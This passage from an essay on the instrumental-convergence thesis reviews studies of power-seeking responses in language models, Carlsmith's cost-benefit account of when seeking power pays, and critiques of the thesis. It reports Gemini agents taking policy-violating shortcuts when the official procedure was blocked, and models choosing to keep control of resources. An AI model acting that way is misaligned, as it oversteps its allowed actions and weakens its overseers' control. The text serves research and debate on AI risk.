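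Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, added a short instruction to each scenario. One version told the model to put its objective first and keep control of the resources it needed. The other told it to be open and to comply when people overrode it. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) gave instrumental responses 82 percent of the time with the first instruction and 3 percent with the second. Smaller versions also responded very differently to the two instructions. The first instruction partly supplies the behavior being tested, so the 82 percent doesn't measure what the model would do on its own.

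Training can also increase or reduce the behavior. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think from different points in its training. The later stages used reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the model's answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and rewards the correct ones. The share of instrumental responses rose from 25 percent before reinforcement learning to 46 percent early in it, then fell to 12 percent by the end.

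The exact figures are uncertain, because two AI judges agreed on only 69 percent of responses on average and 55 percent at the peak. A larger OLMo model also fell, from 36 percent at the start to 22 percent at the end. Alparslan and colleagues point out that a reward for correct mathematics gives a model little direct reason to gather resources. Training an agent to run a business for profit might have a different effect, so their result doesn't show that reinforcement learning generally makes models less inclined to seek power.

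### When seeking power is worth it

Carlsmith thinks people often end the argument too soon, once they have shown that an AI would have some reason to seek power. For the AI to actually seek it, the AI must also be able to plan and care about outcomes far enough ahead, and seeking power must be its best option overall. He divides this last condition into four parts: how satisfied the AI is with its best alternative, how much it values the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, and how badly it wants to avoid failing.

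His example is an employee who could steal $10 million from her company but would then have to live in hiding. Suppose she values that life at 90 and being caught at 0, and her dislike of lying and stealing lowers the value of either outcome by 10. If *p* is her chance of success, the theft is worth 90*p* − 10 to her.

| Value of keeping her job | Chance of success she would need |
|---|---|
| 20 | above 33% |
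| 50 | above 67% |
| 80 | no chance is high enough |

At even odds, the theft is worth 35, so she should stay in any job she values more than that. The mouse that left seeds uneaten in the open made the same sort of comparison.

Carlsmith argues that the classic case for worrying about AI assumes away most of these considerations. If a superintelligent AI could easily take over the world in many ways, its chance of success would be close to 1, and it could choose a method it didn't mind. In the employee's terms, the theft would be worth the full 90, and a job worth 89 wouldn't be enough to keep her honest. He considers such an advantage worryingly plausible but thinks we may well be able to avoid it. Without that advantage, he finds the case much less clear. Thorstad likewise concludes that the main defenses of the thesis don't establish a version strong enough to imply catastrophe.

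The results of *Instrumental Choices* fit Carlsmith's account. Shortcuts became much more common when the researchers made the official procedure fail, which made the honest alternative worse. The researchers then retested the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most shortcuts. With the official procedure blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. This fell to 4 of 18 when the researchers improved the alternative by giving the models an approved way to report that they were stuck. Reminding them of the policy, or stating it in the task instructions, worked equally well. The samples are small, but both the options available to the agents and the rules they were given seem to have affected their behavior.

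### Is the thesis too vague to test?

In October 2026, the pseudonymous critic Arepo made a more basic objection in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*. Arepo argues that people have used the term so loosely that instrumental convergence may never have been a meaningful prediction, and suspects that nobody can fix the definition. On the most charitable reading, Arepo thinks the idea predicts AI behavior much worse than a good general model should. Arepo also counts it among sweeping predictions made before there was evidence, few of which came true, and recommends replacing it with something better grounded.

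The complaint that the thesis is vague is fair when defenders explain away every exception, but it is less convincing against specific versions of the thesis. For example, if Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had found that models took useless shortcuts as often as useful ones, that would have counted against the idea that models act for instrumental reasons.

Defenders see the thesis as a claim about broad types of strategy. The online reference article *instrumental convergence* gives the example of finding a huge alien machine that contains superconducting cables. We could tell that an advanced civilization had built it without knowing what it was for, because builders with many different purposes would use such cables. On this view, the thesis can be informative even if it doesn't predict an agent's exact actions.

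Defenders also have a more capable kind of agent in mind. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) is about AI that substantially surpasses people in every field, including economic and military ones. Households, great tits and language models with a budget tool and a short task are all far less capable than that. A defender can reasonably reply that restraint in weak, closely watched agents is weak evidence of how an agent that nobody could stop would behave.

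If weak agents are the wrong test, as this reply claims, then the wealth of billionaires and the seed stores of nutcrackers can't be evidence for the thesis either. We also can't assume that more powerful agents always store more. The dominant willow tits carried the least fat because they could take food whenever they wanted it. A defender of the thesis might count that access as a resource, but an AI with secure access to everything it needed could likewise have less reason to stockpile.

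Weak agents could also be dangerous without meeting Carlsmith's conditions. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that training may give models a tendency to seek power for its own sake. A model that is very good at hacking but bad at judging whether a larger plan makes sense could carry out harmful steps of a plan that had no chance of working. Fear of failure wouldn't restrain an agent that misjudged its chances, so Taylor recommends more effort to limit what AI systems can do.
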